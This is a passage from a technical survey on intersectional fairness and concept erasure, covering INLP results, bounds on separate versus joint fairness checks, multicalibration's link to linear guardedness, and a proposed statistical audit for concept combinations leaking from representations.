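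On the biographies, the intersectional versions did not reduce the average gap further. Using all groups reduced the largest gap from 29.1 to 24.2 points with the smaller allowance, but the F1 score fell from 0.949 to 0.917. Using only the full intersections slightly increased the largest gap. The results have no error margins, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that INLP in particular benefits from using intersectional groups. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) goes further, saying their work shows that methods based on independent groups are prone to gerrymandering. The numbers support this stronger claim for hate speech with the larger allowance, but hardly support it elsewhere.

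Training classifiers with explicit limits on the gaps worked better than editing representations. Subramanian and colleagues did this through a game much like the one between the Learner and the Auditor. With limits on single attributes only, the average gap was 4.8 points on hate speech and 4.1 on occupations under the 5% allowance. Adding intersectional limits did not lower these averages, but on hate speech, limits on all 80 groups reduced the largest gap from 23.0 to 13.5 points.

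None of this measures whether a probe can still read a combination from the representations. A combination could remain readable without affecting the main classifier, and the gaps would then be small despite the leak. A gap can also remain after perfect erasure, because a true-positive rate covers only people who share a label. In the second dataset, 90% of the surgeons are men and 87% of the nurses are women. As in the X-ray example, a representation that hides gender overall but still predicts occupation must reveal gender within at least one occupation. This may be one reason INLP made so little difference to the biographies, though Subramanian and colleagues did not test it.

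### Later tests of INLP

Maheshwari and colleagues retested the extended version of INLP along with two other fairness methods and a data-augmentation technique. They did not compare the three ways of fitting extended INLP. They used the tweets, the CelebA photographs and two sets of written answers labelled for anxiety and for skill with numbers. They added sensitive attributes one at a time, up to four, and tracked how well each method served the worst-off group.

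The benefits shrank as the number of attributes grew. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling, the best method beat an ordinary classifier by 0.26 with one attribute but by only 0.03 with four. With three or more attributes, most methods did about as well as the ordinary classifier or worse. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the general decline to the shrinking number of training examples per group.

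INLP made little difference in the main comparison. With all the attributes, the worst-off group's false-positive rate on CelebA was 34% with INLP and 36% without it, each plus or minus four points. On the anxiety data, it was 49% with INLP and 50% without it, each plus or minus three points. In one test, on the number-skills data with three attributes, INLP was the only fairness method that did no worse than the ordinary classifier.

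Gaps between groups can also shrink because a model performs worse for everyone. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) used INLP to remove only gender from representations of biographies covering 28 professions. A combined measure of the gap between men and women fell from 15.7 to 12.1 points. But the true-positive rate also fell for both, from 80.6% to 78.9% for women and from 78.7% to 76.8% for men, and the gap grew in 14% of the professions. Even for a single concept, then, a change in these gaps is poor evidence of what was removed from the representation.

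### When separate checks are enough

Molina and Loiseau looked for conditions under which fairness on each attribute guarantees fairness at the intersections. They compared groups by the logarithm of the ratio of their acceptance rates, regardless of group size, so equal rates score zero.

Suppose the attributes are independent of one another in the population and also among the people whom the classifier accepts. Bayes' rule then gives

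P(accept | a₁, …, a_d) / P(accept) = [ P(accept | a₁) / P(accept) ] × … × [ P(accept | a_d) / P(accept) ]

The ratios for the separate attributes multiply. If every attribute passes its test exactly, each ratio is 1 and all the cells have the same acceptance rate. But small gaps compound. If the better-treated half has 1.2 times the acceptance rate of the other half on each of three attributes, the best cell has 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times the acceptance rate of the worst.

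Molina and Loiseau's main result covers all decisions, so it also requires the attributes to be independent among the people the classifier rejects. Under these conditions, intersectional unfairness is at most the sum of the marginal terms.

For a yes-or-no decision, these conditions are even stricter than they look. By the law of total covariance, the covariance between two attributes in the population is the average of their covariances among accepted and rejected people, plus a term proportional to

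( E[a | accept] − E[a | reject] ) × ( E[b | accept] − E[b | reject] )

If all the covariances are zero, this product must also be zero, so the decision can be associated with at most one of the two attributes. Therefore, when gender and race are independent, a classifier that favours men and also white people always violates the conditions. Molina and Loiseau don't use this argument, but they also say that the conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

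The first condition also doesn't guarantee the second. In another of the paper's examples, two attributes are independent, each is held by half the population, and the decision is a noisy parity of the two. People with exactly one attribute are accepted 75% of the time, three times the 25% rate for everyone else. On each attribute alone, the acceptance rates are equal at 50%. But the attributes are no longer independent among accepted people, because three quarters of them have exactly one.

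For the general case, Molina and Loiseau prove a bound that holds with high probability. Choose a decision at random, then choose two people at random from those who received it, and compare how likely that decision was for their respective cells. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio is no larger than

2√2 × s / √δ + (the sum of the marginal terms)

s measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two independence conditions. It is based on the logarithm of the ratio of a cell's actual probability to the probability it would have if the attributes were independent. If σ is the standard deviation of this logarithm in the population, and σ_Y is its counterpart among people who received the same decision, then s = (σ^(2/3) + σ_Y^(2/3))^(3/2). When both conditions hold, s is zero and only the marginal terms remain.

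The bound is usually too loose to certify anything. In the noisy parity example, σ is zero, σ_Y is about 0.48 and the marginal terms vanish. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 4.25, which allows one cell to have 70 times the acceptance rate of another, although the true ratio is three. The bound also leaves out a share δ of all pairs, so it can miss unfairness to very small groups, as weighting by size can.

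Molina and Loiseau found that the bound was also far too high on real data. They trained a classifier to predict poverty from almost 2.5 million records in the 1990 US census, and examined 12 sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum of the marginal terms alone approximated intersectional unfairness reasonably well. But when they generated random distributions over ten attributes, the sum was close to zero whatever the true unfairness, because each attribute's rate averages over 512 combinations of the other nine attributes and the differences cancel out. How well separate checks approximate intersectional unfairness depends on the data, and which case applies cannot be determined from the checks alone.

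A compromise is to check some attributes jointly. Molina and Loiseau's procedure starts with single attributes and repeatedly merges the two sets whose merger leaves s smallest, as long as the data contain every combination of values within the merged set. The approximation improved on the census data, and it converges to the true value with unlimited data. The procedure works because attributes that interact strongly are tested together, so the sum needs to hold only between sets.

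The quantities in their paper also give an exact answer to the question of what separate tests miss. *Total correlation*, written C, measures how far several variables are from independence, in bits. It is the sum of their separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. For concepts A₁ to A_d and any representation X with finitely many values,

I(X; A₁, …, A_d) = I(X; A₁) + … + I(X; A_d) + C(A₁, …, A_d | X) − C(A₁, …, A_d)

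Molina and Loiseau write this for a classifier's decision, but the algebra is the same for a representation. If X is independent of each concept, the terms for the single concepts vanish, and the information X carries about the cell equals the increase in total correlation once X is known. In the exact parity example, the concepts are independent at first, and knowing X makes them fully dependent, which raises the total correlation by one bit. In the noisy version, the increase is 0.19 bits. Separate checks are therefore sufficient exactly when knowing X leaves the dependence between the concepts unchanged.

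An evaluator can estimate this change for a single decision by counting. But if X is a representation with hundreds of coordinates, every input may have a different value of X, so the evaluator would need a model that predicts the concepts jointly from X.

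## Multicalibration and what it says about probes

Subgroup fairness applies to yes-or-no decisions, but many systems output a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. For these systems, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced two conditions that must hold on every group in a large class. Linear guardedness is a special case of both, so results about groups of people also apply to probes.

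### Three conditions on a predictor

A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 40% of the applicants with a prediction of 40% repay. *Multiaccuracy* requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome in every group in the class. *Multicalibration* requires the predictor to be calibrated within every group. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), p(x) the prediction and g(x) membership in a group, the exact versions are

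Multiaccuracy: E[ g(x) (y − p(x)) ] = 0 for every g

Multicalibration: E[ g(x) (y − p(x)) | p(x) = v ] = 0 for every g and every value v

The three conditions differ in a constructed example with four equally large groups of applicants. In each group, the predictor gives half the applicants a 40% chance of repaying and the other half a 60% chance. The table shows how many actually repay.

| Applicants | Prediction 40% | Prediction 60% | Both |
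|---|---|---|---|
| Young and rural | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Young and urban | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Older and rural | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Older and urban | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| All | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The predictor is calibrated overall and for young, older, rural and urban applicants. It is also multiaccurate on all four intersections, because each has a repayment rate and an average prediction of 50%. But it isn't multicalibrated on them, because among young rural applicants, those with the lower prediction are more likely to repay. A lender who accepts only predictions of 60% would therefore choose the worse half of that group.

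*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example that separates multiaccuracy from multicalibration. Everyone has a 50% chance of the outcome, but the predictor assigns 0% to half the people and 100% to the other half. The predictor is multiaccurate on the population as a whole because its average is right, although every individual prediction is off by 50 percentage points, the largest error possible here.

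Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the size of the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the error per member, but only for groups above a minimum share γ of the population. To reach multiaccuracy with tolerance α, their method needs about 1/(α²γ) labelled examples, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. For a group that makes up one in 10,000 people and a tolerance of ten percentage points, that is at least a million examples.

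### Finding and correcting violations

The multicalibration algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone, though it can also start from an existing predictor. It looks for a group and a prediction level at which the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than the tolerance. It shifts those people's predictions by the difference, sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, and searches again. It stops when it finds no more such differences.

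In the lending example, suppose each entry of the table stands for 100 applicants with the same chance of repaying. The first correction could raise the 40% predictions for young rural applicants to 60%. All 200 young rural applicants are now predicted at 60%, but only half of them repay, so the next correction lowers all of them to 50%. The older urban applicants also end up at 50%, and the other two groups at 20% and 80%. The predictor is now multicalibrated even though it no longer distinguishes the young rural applicants with a 60% chance of repaying from those with a 40% chance, because calibration within a group doesn't require the right probability for each member.

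The algorithm must stop because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Suppose n people share a group and a level, and their true probabilities are on average δ above their predictions. Raising the predictions by δ reduces the sum of squared differences by

2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ²

If everyone starts at 50%, this sum is at most a quarter of the population size, and it can't fall below zero. If each correction applies to at least a share β of the population and closes a gap of at least α, there can be at most 1/(4α²β) corrections. For gaps of ten percentage points and shares of 1%, the limit is 2,500. This limit assumes exact averages. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar limit, with larger constants, for averages estimated from samples.

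Working from samples creates another difficulty. Each correction changes which people share a level, so later checks depend on earlier answers, and reusing the same data could fit the predictor to chance patterns in the sample. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues run the checks through a differentially private mechanism, which adds noise and releases a new estimate only when the current prediction is clearly wrong.

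When there are too many groups to check one by one, a weak agnostic learner can do the search instead. For one prediction level, the algorithm labels each person at that level with half the difference between prediction and outcome, and everyone else with zero. If the predictions are too high or too low for some group at that level, membership in the group correlates with these labels. The learner then returns a rule that also correlates with them, though perhaps less strongly. Shifting the predictions along this rule reduces the squared error even if the rule isn't a group in the class, so the argument that the algorithm stops still holds.

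The search can only find errors on groups in its class. In the lending example, the errors at each level cancel out for each attribute taken alone, so a learner restricted to single attributes would find nothing and leave the predictor unchanged. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that any multicalibration algorithm can serve as a weak agnostic learner, so the search is as hard in the worst case as auditing for subgroup fairness.

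### Guardedness in the same terms

The following translation is a derivation from the published definitions, and no publication has tested it. Let the inputs be texts and the outcome be whether a text has concept t, coded as 1 or 0. Probes take the place of groups, so g(x) becomes f(X), the score that a linear probe computes from the representation X. Now consider a predictor that ignores the text and always outputs the base rate E[t]. It is multiaccurate against all linear probes if

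E[ f(X) (t − E[t]) ] = 0 for every linear f

The left side is the covariance between f(X) and t. It is zero for every linear probe f exactly when every coordinate of X has zero covariance with t, a condition called linear guardedness.

The multicalibration algorithm reaches this condition by changing the predictor until no group reveals an error, whereas an eraser keeps the prediction at the base rate and edits X until no probe reveals one. A constant prediction has only one level, so here multicalibration requires nothing more than multiaccuracy.

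The two conditions differ when someone knows another label W and wants to predict Z. In the constructed hospital example, W is pneumothorax and Z is a chest tube. The best prediction from W alone is P(Z = 1 | W), which is 80% with pneumothorax and 20% without. Because these values differ, holding the prediction constant also holds W constant. Multicalibration against linear probes therefore requires X to have zero covariance with Z within each value of W. Task-Conditional LEACE imposes this same condition, and the two numerical targets it erases are this predictor's errors, separated by W.

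The translation fails if P(Z = 1 | W) is the same for both values of W. In the parity example, where W and Z are the two concepts, the prediction is always 50%. Both values of W therefore fall into one level, and the predictor passes despite the leak.

The definition of multicalibration in *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem. It divides the inputs into parts and requires each function in the class to have almost no covariance with the outcome inside each part. If the parts are the values of W, this is the condition for guarding Z within each value of W, whether or not the predictions differ.

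### How much weaker multiaccuracy is

Multiaccuracy of P(Z = 1 | W) requires only that the covariances within the two diagnosis groups average to zero, so leaks in opposite directions can cancel. Let X be +1 for the hospital's patients who have both pneumothorax and a tube, or neither, and −1 for the others. The covariance between X and Z is +0.32 among patients with pneumothorax and −0.32 among the rest. The average is zero, so the prediction is multiaccurate, but X and the diagnosis together identify every patient with a tube.

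*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) measures the weakness more generally. It constructs a predictor that is multiaccurate against a class of rules, one of which predicts the outcome with at least 75% accuracy, yet no way of turning the predictor's outputs into guesses beats a coin flip. If the class contains a rule with more than 75% accuracy, guessing "yes" for predictions above 50% does beat chance, but the error rate is only guaranteed to be at most twice the rule's. For example, if the rule is 90% accurate, the guesses are only guaranteed to be 80% accurate.

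Adding calibration over the whole population to multiaccuracy closes this gap, even without calibration within each group. Casacuberta and colleagues call this combination *calibrated multiaccuracy*. It makes the guesses at least as accurate as those of the best rule in the class. A calibrated predictor can be uninformative only if it stays near 50%, and multiaccuracy prevents that when some rule in the class predicts the outcome.

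Calibrated multiaccuracy also takes far fewer calls to the weak learner than multicalibration. If the learner's rules have a correlation of β with their labels, calibrated multiaccuracy takes about 1/β² calls, as multiaccuracy does alone. Multicalibration with tolerance τ takes about 1/(τ²β⁴). If β and τ are both 0.1, that is about 100 calls compared with a million, before constant factors.

In the erasure setting, overall calibration holds automatically because both E[t] and P(Z = 1 | W) are actual frequencies. If P(Z = 1 | W) is multiaccurate against a class of probes with scores between −1 and 1, the theorem implies that no probe in the class correlates with Z better than the best guess from W does. This guarantee has the same flaw as judging erasure by comparison with the diagnosis alone, as evaluators have done. In the hospital example, the diagnosis predicts the tube with 80% accuracy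 and X alone does no better than the base rate, but the two together are always right. Multicalibration detects this leak because it checks each diagnosis separately.

Whether a probe finds the leak also depends on its form. The linear attacker that He and colleagues trained received the diagnosis but had to use the same direction in X for both diagnoses. In the hospital example, such an attacker would rank every patient correctly within one diagnosis and every patient wrongly within the other, giving it a conditional AUROC of 0.5. A separate linear probe for each diagnosis would find the leak, and an MLP could too, because it can combine the diagnosis with X.

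Even multicalibration can miss leaks if it allows a small average error and there are many prediction levels. Dwork and colleagues give an example with m levels and m groups, in which each group exposes an error at only one level. For any one group, the error averaged over the levels is at most 1/(2m), or 0.005 for 100 levels. But if an auditor picks the worst group at each level before averaging, the error is about one third. Dwork and colleagues call the condition that rules this out *strict multicalibration*.

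For probes, W might be one of 100 topics, each with its own direction in X that reveals Z. Any single probe would work in only one topic, so on average it would seem to reveal little about Z, even though Z would be readable in every topic. An evaluator should therefore fit a new probe within each topic. The distinction between strict and ordinary error hardly matters when W has only two or three values, because Dwork and colleagues prove that, apart from rounding, the strict error is at most the ordinary error multiplied by the number of levels.

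### Searching over probes and over combinations

An erasure test and a fairness audit both look for a large covariance, but they hold different things fixed. The erasure test fixes a concept and searches for a probe that predicts it. The subgroup audit of Kearns and colleagues fixes a classifier and searches for a group that its decisions favour or disfavour. An evaluator who wants to know whether any combination of concepts can be read from X has to search over both, for the largest value of

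| Cov( f(X), g(A, B, …) ) |

where f is any probe in a class F, scaled to unit variance, and g is any combination of concepts in a class G.

One search can't replace the other. Suppose the concepts A and B are independent and evenly split. Let n be a random sign, equally likely to be +1 or −1 and unrelated to the concepts, and let X have the two coordinates n and n·ab.

- Every linear probe fails for every combination of A and B, because the random sign makes both coordinates average zero in each cell.
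- Every probe for A alone or B alone fails, however flexible it is, because X is independent of each concept.
- A probe that multiplies the two coordinates gets ab and so reads the parity perfectly.

A better probe for single concepts would miss this leak, and so would linear probes for a longer list of combinations. The representation is constructed, but it shows why an evaluator has to report both the class of combinations tested and the class of probes used.

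The game between the Learner and the Auditor also involves two searches. Their aims are opposed, whereas both searches in a test for leaks are meant to maximize the covariance.

### What a passed search guarantees

If a probe class and a set of combinations pass, the result also covers some untested functions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration against a class extends to weighted sums of its functions, with a tolerance that grows in proportion to the total size of the weights. Because covariances add term by term, the same holds for combinations of concepts.

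This gives a reason to test products rather than conjunctions. Suppose a probe's covariance with each of a, b and ab is at most α. The formula for a conjunction gives each of them a weight of one quarter, so the covariance with "A and B" is at most 3α/4. Going the other way is much worse. The parity is

ab = 1 − 2·1[A] − 2·1[B] + 4·1[A and B]

so if the tests cover A, B and their conjunction with tolerance α, the covariance with the parity could be as large as 8α. For the product of three concepts, the corresponding figure is 26α. With exact zeros the choice makes no difference, but estimates from real data are never exactly zero.

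The guarantee doesn't extend to thresholds. Gopalan and colleagues show that a predictor can be multicalibrated against a class of functions and still do worse than a rule that thresholds one of them. Linear guardedness has the same gap, as the earlier example with values of ±2 and ±1 shows. The guarantee also doesn't cover products of coordinates unless F contains them, or combinations of three concepts if G stops at pairs.

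### The cost of multicalibration

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how much data multicalibration requires, up to logarithmic factors. The error ε is the worst group's total calibration error, summed over all prediction levels and weighted by how many people each level affects. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² examples, because a predictor can always output the overall average. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³, even if the predictor can use randomness. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, rather than four times as much for ordinary calibration. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed about 1/ε⁷ examples when its error is converted to the same measure.

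The lower bound comes from a simple population with about 1/ε types of people, ordered so that the chance of the outcome rises from one type to the next. A small family of groups, whose number grows slowly as ε shrinks, forces any multicalibrated predictor to estimate the chance for almost every type separately. If the number of groups is fixed, the need for extra examples eventually disappears, because the predictor can use the average outcome of each cell. But k groups can create 2^k cells, so this takes about 2^k/ε² examples. With ten groups, that is fewer than 1/ε³ only when the error ε is below roughly one in a thousand, ignoring constants.

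*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis to predictors that output several related quantities and must be calibrated at every combination of their values. The number of samples required rises to about 1/ε⁴ in its examples with two levels and 1/ε⁵ in its example with three.

These requirements apply to learning a new predictor. An erasure test with a fixed prediction, such as the base rate or one frequency for each value of W, avoids most of them because the evaluator only has to estimate covariances. They matter if the evaluator trains a model to predict several concepts jointly from X and wants its probabilities to be reliable for every combination.

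## An audit that searches for combinations

Because an erasure test only needs to estimate covariances, an auditor can use one dataset to test many combinations of concepts. The audit could have six steps.

1. Choose the concepts and d, the largest number of concepts in a combination.
2. Label every text for all the concepts.
3. Split the texts into three parts, for erasing, searching and confirming.
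4. Fit the eraser on the first part and apply it to all three. Then search the second part for a combination that some probe can read.
5. Freeze the probes and the list of combinations, and score them on the third part.
6. Report the combination that leaks most, along with how common it is and how uncertain its score is.

Each step uses established results on concept erasure, fairness auditing or sampling. But the procedure as a whole is not a recognised standard, and no one has published a test of it.

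The X-ray study by He and colleagues comes closest to such an audit, though it covers only one pair of labels. They kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data so that an attacker couldn't score well by recognising patients. For a language model, texts from the same document or author should stay together.

### Labels and the size of combinations

Every text needs a label for every concept. If one team labels some texts for viruses and another team labels different texts for laboratory instructions, nobody can tell which texts contain both.

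Labelling errors hide large combinations more than small ones. Suppose labellers get each concept wrong in 5% of texts, independently and at random. One error flips the sign of a product, and a second error flips it back. On average, the errors in each concept multiply the product's measured covariance with the representation by 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9. A single concept therefore keeps 90% of its covariance, a product of three keeps 73%, and a product of ten keeps 35%.

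The choice of d is a compromise. With d = 2, the audit can't detect a representation that holds only the parity of three concepts. But larger combinations quickly become rare. If independent concepts each occur in 10% of texts, a given pair occurs in one text in 100, a given triple in one in 1,000, and a given set of four in one in 10,000.

The auditor should set a minimum number of examples for each combination in advance. He and colleagues fitted an eraser only if each of the four combinations of their two labels had at least 50 images. On the CelebA photographs, they required 100 images per combination in every test set. The audit report should list combinations that fall below the minimum as untested.

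An unlabelled concept is harder to deal with. If the representation equals abc and concept C has no label, every test on A and B will pass. With little extra work, the auditor can at least include properties that come with the data, such as language, source and document type.

### The linear version

The linear version tests whether the representation has zero covariance with each concept and with each product of up to d concepts. Write f_S for the product of the ±1 codes of the concepts in a set S, which has k members. A conjunction of these concepts specifies whether each one is present (s = +1) or absent (s = −1). The identity for two and three concepts extends to

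1[conjunction] = (1/2^k) × Σ s_T f_T

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, s_T is the product of the signs in T, and the empty subset contributes 1. In the other direction,

f_S = Σ s_S × 1[conjunction]

where the sum runs over all 2^k conjunctions of the concepts in S.

Because covariances add up term by term, the first formula implies that if a representation has zero covariance with every product of up to d concepts, it also has zero covariance with every conjunction of up to d concepts. The second formula gives the converse. By the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, the representation therefore linearly guards every conjunction of up to d concepts, including those with negations, exactly when its covariance with each of these products is zero. This holds even if the concepts are rare or associated with one another.

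The number of features is much smaller than the number of conjunctions they cover. For ten concepts, the counts are as follows.

| Largest combination | Features to test | Conjunctions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 concept | 10 | 20 |
| 2 concepts | 55 | 200 |
| 3 concepts | 175 | 1,160 |
| 10 concepts | 1,023 | 59,048 |

The 55 features at order 2 are the ten concepts and their 45 pairwise products. Adding the 120 products of three concepts brings the total to 175.

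Estimated covariances are never exactly zero, so the auditor needs a threshold. One way to set it is to fit a linear probe for each feature on the search texts and measure how well its scores correlate with that feature on the confirmation texts. With 73,400 confirmation texts, the correlation of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.004. If the threshold is 0.015, the chance that any of 1,023 useless probes has a correlation above it is less than 5%.

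This test can still miss weak leaks. Suppose a representation has 768 coordinates, the search part also contains 73,400 texts, and the best possible linear probe for some feature has a correlation of 0.04 with that feature. Estimation noise would reduce the trained probe's average correlation on new texts to about 0.015, so the audit would miss the leak about half the time.

Such a leak matters more when the property is rare. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.04 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.52 for a property of half the texts, but 0.82 for a combination found in one text in 1,024. The auditor should therefore score the conjunctions themselves as well as the products.

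### Telling a combination from its parts

A probe may correlate with a product simply because it detects one of the concepts in it. Suppose A and B are independent and each occurs in 1% of texts. Their product ab has a correlation of about −0.70 with each of a and b, which together account for 98% of its variance. A probe for A alone would therefore seem to detect the product.

The auditor can avoid this by subtracting each concept's mean before multiplying:

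(a − E[a]) (b − E[b])

When the concepts are independent, this centred product is uncorrelated with both of them. If they are associated, the auditor can predict the product from a and b by linear regression and test only the remainder. Both features differ from ab only by a constant and multiples of a and b. So if the covariances with a and b are zero, the covariance with either feature is zero exactly when the covariance with ab is zero. Using either feature in place of ab helps the auditor identify the source of a leak without weakening the guarantee.

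If recipients are allowed to read one of the concepts, like the diagnosis in the X-ray example, a probe may find a combination merely because it can read that concept. The auditor should then test the other concept separately for each value of the permitted one.

### The nonlinear version

For nonlinear probes, covariances with the raw coordinates are not enough. The auditor can alternate between two steps instead.

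- Train a probe, such as an MLP, to predict the current combination from the representation.
- Keep the probe fixed and find the combination that correlates best with its output. This becomes the target for the next round.

For example, suppose A and B are independent, each occurs in half the texts, and the search starts with A. The first probe flags 60% of the texts that have both concepts and 20% of all others. Its flags correlate at 0.22 with A and 0.38 with "A and B", so the next probe trains on "A and B".

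The second step applies Kearns and colleagues' method for auditing a classifier, with the probe's output in place of the classifier's decisions. With ten concepts, this requires no learning, because a computer can average the probe's output in each of the 1,024 cells and use these averages to calculate the correlations with all 59,048 groups. Even with 30 concepts, there are only 34,280 conjunctions of up to three. Without that limit there would be about 200 trillion, and the auditor would have to train a classifier to predict the probe's output from the concept labels. This search can fail, since auditing is hard in the worst case.

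If both steps find their best answers on the search data, the correlation never falls from one round to the next, but the search can still settle on a weak leak when a stronger one exists. In the parity example, a probe for A has nothing to learn, so its output is noise and doesn't reveal that the parity is readable. The auditor should therefore start a separate search from each feature. With ten concepts and combinations of up to three, that means 175 searches.

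Training also has to keep the probe from ignoring rare combinations. When He and colleagues trained their attackers, they gave both classes equal total weight, so the attackers couldn't do well by always predicting the more common class. Using several kinds of probe helps too, because nearest-neighbour classifiers have found traces of erased concepts that an MLP missed.

### How many texts the audit needs

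Suppose the auditor has frozen a probe that flags some texts and wants to estimate one probability for each group, such as the chance that a text belongs to the group and gets flagged. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes misses the true probability by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For M groups, the chance that at least one estimate is off by this much is at most M times as large. (This is called a union bound.) To keep it below 5%, the auditor needs

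n ≥ ln(2M / 0.05) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01, testing one group takes about 18,400 texts, and testing all 59,048 takes about 73,400. That is only about four times as many, because the number of groups appears only inside the logarithm.

The three parts of the data can differ in size. If the search finds one leak, 18,400 new texts are enough to estimate one probability for that leak to the same precision. The auditor needs the larger number to make a statement about every group.

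But an error of 0.01 is far too large for rare groups. If all ten concepts are independent and evenly split, each cell contains one text in 1,024. The chance that a text belongs to a given cell and gets flagged is then at most 0.001, so an auditor learns almost nothing about how often the probe flags texts in that cell from an estimate accurate to within 0.01. A sample of 73,400 texts contains only about 72 from the cell. Even if the auditor studies only this cell, the same inequality allows an error of 16 percentage points in the estimated share of those texts that the probe flags. To reduce the error to one point, the auditor would need 18,400 texts from the cell, or about 19 million texts drawn at random.

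An auditor who suspects a particular rare combination should search specifically for texts that contain it. They then need another source for its true frequency, because a sample collected this way doesn't show how common the combination is.

The union bound also makes the margin of error wider than necessary because it ignores the overlap between groups. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to estimate a shared margin from the data. They repeatedly draw a sample of the same size from the held-out data, with replacement, recompute every group's gap, and record the largest deviation from the original estimates. The 95th percentile of these deviations gives a margin that covers all the groups together.

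This fails for small groups if taken literally, because their estimates vary so much that they would determine the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each deviation by factors based on the group's share of the population before finding the largest. They then rescale the margins so that each group above a chosen size gets a margin that shrinks inversely with the square root of its sample size. The guarantee holds for large samples.

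They use a less strict standard for flagging bad groups than for certifying good ones, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance. Using data on 6,781 defendants, they tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average under COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and allowed up to 10% of the flags to be wrong on average. An erasure audit could use the same standard to list suspicious combinations for further tests, but not to declare the others safe.

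### Why the probes must be fixed before confirmation

The calculation for 59,048 groups assumes that the probe doesn't depend on the confirmation texts. If the auditor trains the probe on those texts, it also fits their chance patterns. With 768 coordinates and 73,400 texts, a linear probe trained on a random label has a correlation of about 0.10 with that label on its training data. On new texts, the correlation averages zero, with a standard error of 0.004.

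Kearns and colleagues prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every classifier in one class and every group in another, so it remains valid even if someone chooses the classifier and the group after seeing the data. The sample it requires grows with the sum of the two classes' *VC dimensions*. A class's VC dimension is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. This dimension is at most 15 for the 59,048 groups and 769 for linear threshold rules on 768 coordinates. Freezing the probe removes the 769 from the sum.

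For the same reason, the auditor can't keep reusing the confirmation texts. If they adjust the eraser after a bad score and retest it on the same texts, the new version may pass only because it suits those texts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that repeated use of a held-out set easily leads to this kind of overfitting. It also gives a method, based on differential privacy, for validating many hypotheses on one held-out set even when each hypothesis depends on earlier results. Without such a method, the auditor needs new confirmation texts after every change.

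The eraser's own data can't serve for confirmation either, because LEACE makes linear probes fail there by design.

### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no leak because there is none, because the sample was too small, or because the search was poor. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe two ways to handle a small sample. An "optimist" assumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" assumes it is unfair until the data show that it treats every group well enough.

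The choice can decide whether the representation passes. Suppose the confirmation part has 72 texts with some combination and many thousands without it, and the auditor accepts an AUROC of up to 0.55. If the probe scores 0.60, a one-sided 95% interval extends down to about 0.54, so the optimist passes the representation. If the probe scores 0.50, which is no better than guessing, the interval extends up to about 0.56, so the pessimist fails it.

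More data makes a safe representation more likely to pass the pessimist's test and a leaky one more likely to fail the optimist's test. A developer who collects too little data therefore benefits from the optimist's test, so an auditor who wants to claim that a combination doesn't leak should use the pessimist's test.

Some audits use the optimist's rule. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence intervals for the gaps between groups and the population include zero. Small groups have wide intervals, which often include zero even when the true gap is large.

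Filling gaps in the data with assumptions can also hide a problem. Molina and Loiseau note that with ten yes-or-no attributes, a dataset very likely has at least one cell with few or no examples. Some estimators add a small constant to every count to calculate a rate for such cells. An empty cell then gets the same estimated rate for every outcome, so it won't appear to be the worst cell even if it is.

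A poor search is harder to recognise. In the X-ray study, the data for choosing between the linear attacker and the MLP contained only one to nine images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to compare the attackers within each diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore chose by overall AUROC and sometimes picked the linear attacker. For BiomedCLIP, the chosen attackers had a conditional AUROC of 0.648, while the MLP alone reached 0.731.

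Better optimisation software doesn't fully solve this. If an auditor writes the search for a group as an integer program, the solver's failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Hsu and colleagues warn that these solvers are fast partly because they use shortcuts that can miss a valid solution.

Two checks would help the auditor interpret a failed search. First, the auditor could shuffle the labels between texts, keeping each text's set of labels together, and rerun the search to see what it finds by chance. He and colleagues ran a similar check, shuffling one label within groups. Second, the auditor could plant a leak by adding small multiples of ab to the edited representations along a random direction, and find the smallest one that the search detects. This second check is untested, and it measures sensitivity only to leaks that resemble the planted one.

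### Reporting the worst case

The report should list the worst combination, its base rate, the number of confirmation texts that have it, and the AUROC with its interval. Accuracy can't replace AUROC here, because it barely changes when a rare combination leaks. The report should also list the probes and combinations the audit covered.

AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a probe would raise, so the auditor should also report the chance that a flagged text has the combination. For the flag on two concepts that each appear in 1% of texts, this chance was only 1% despite a nearly perfect AUROC.

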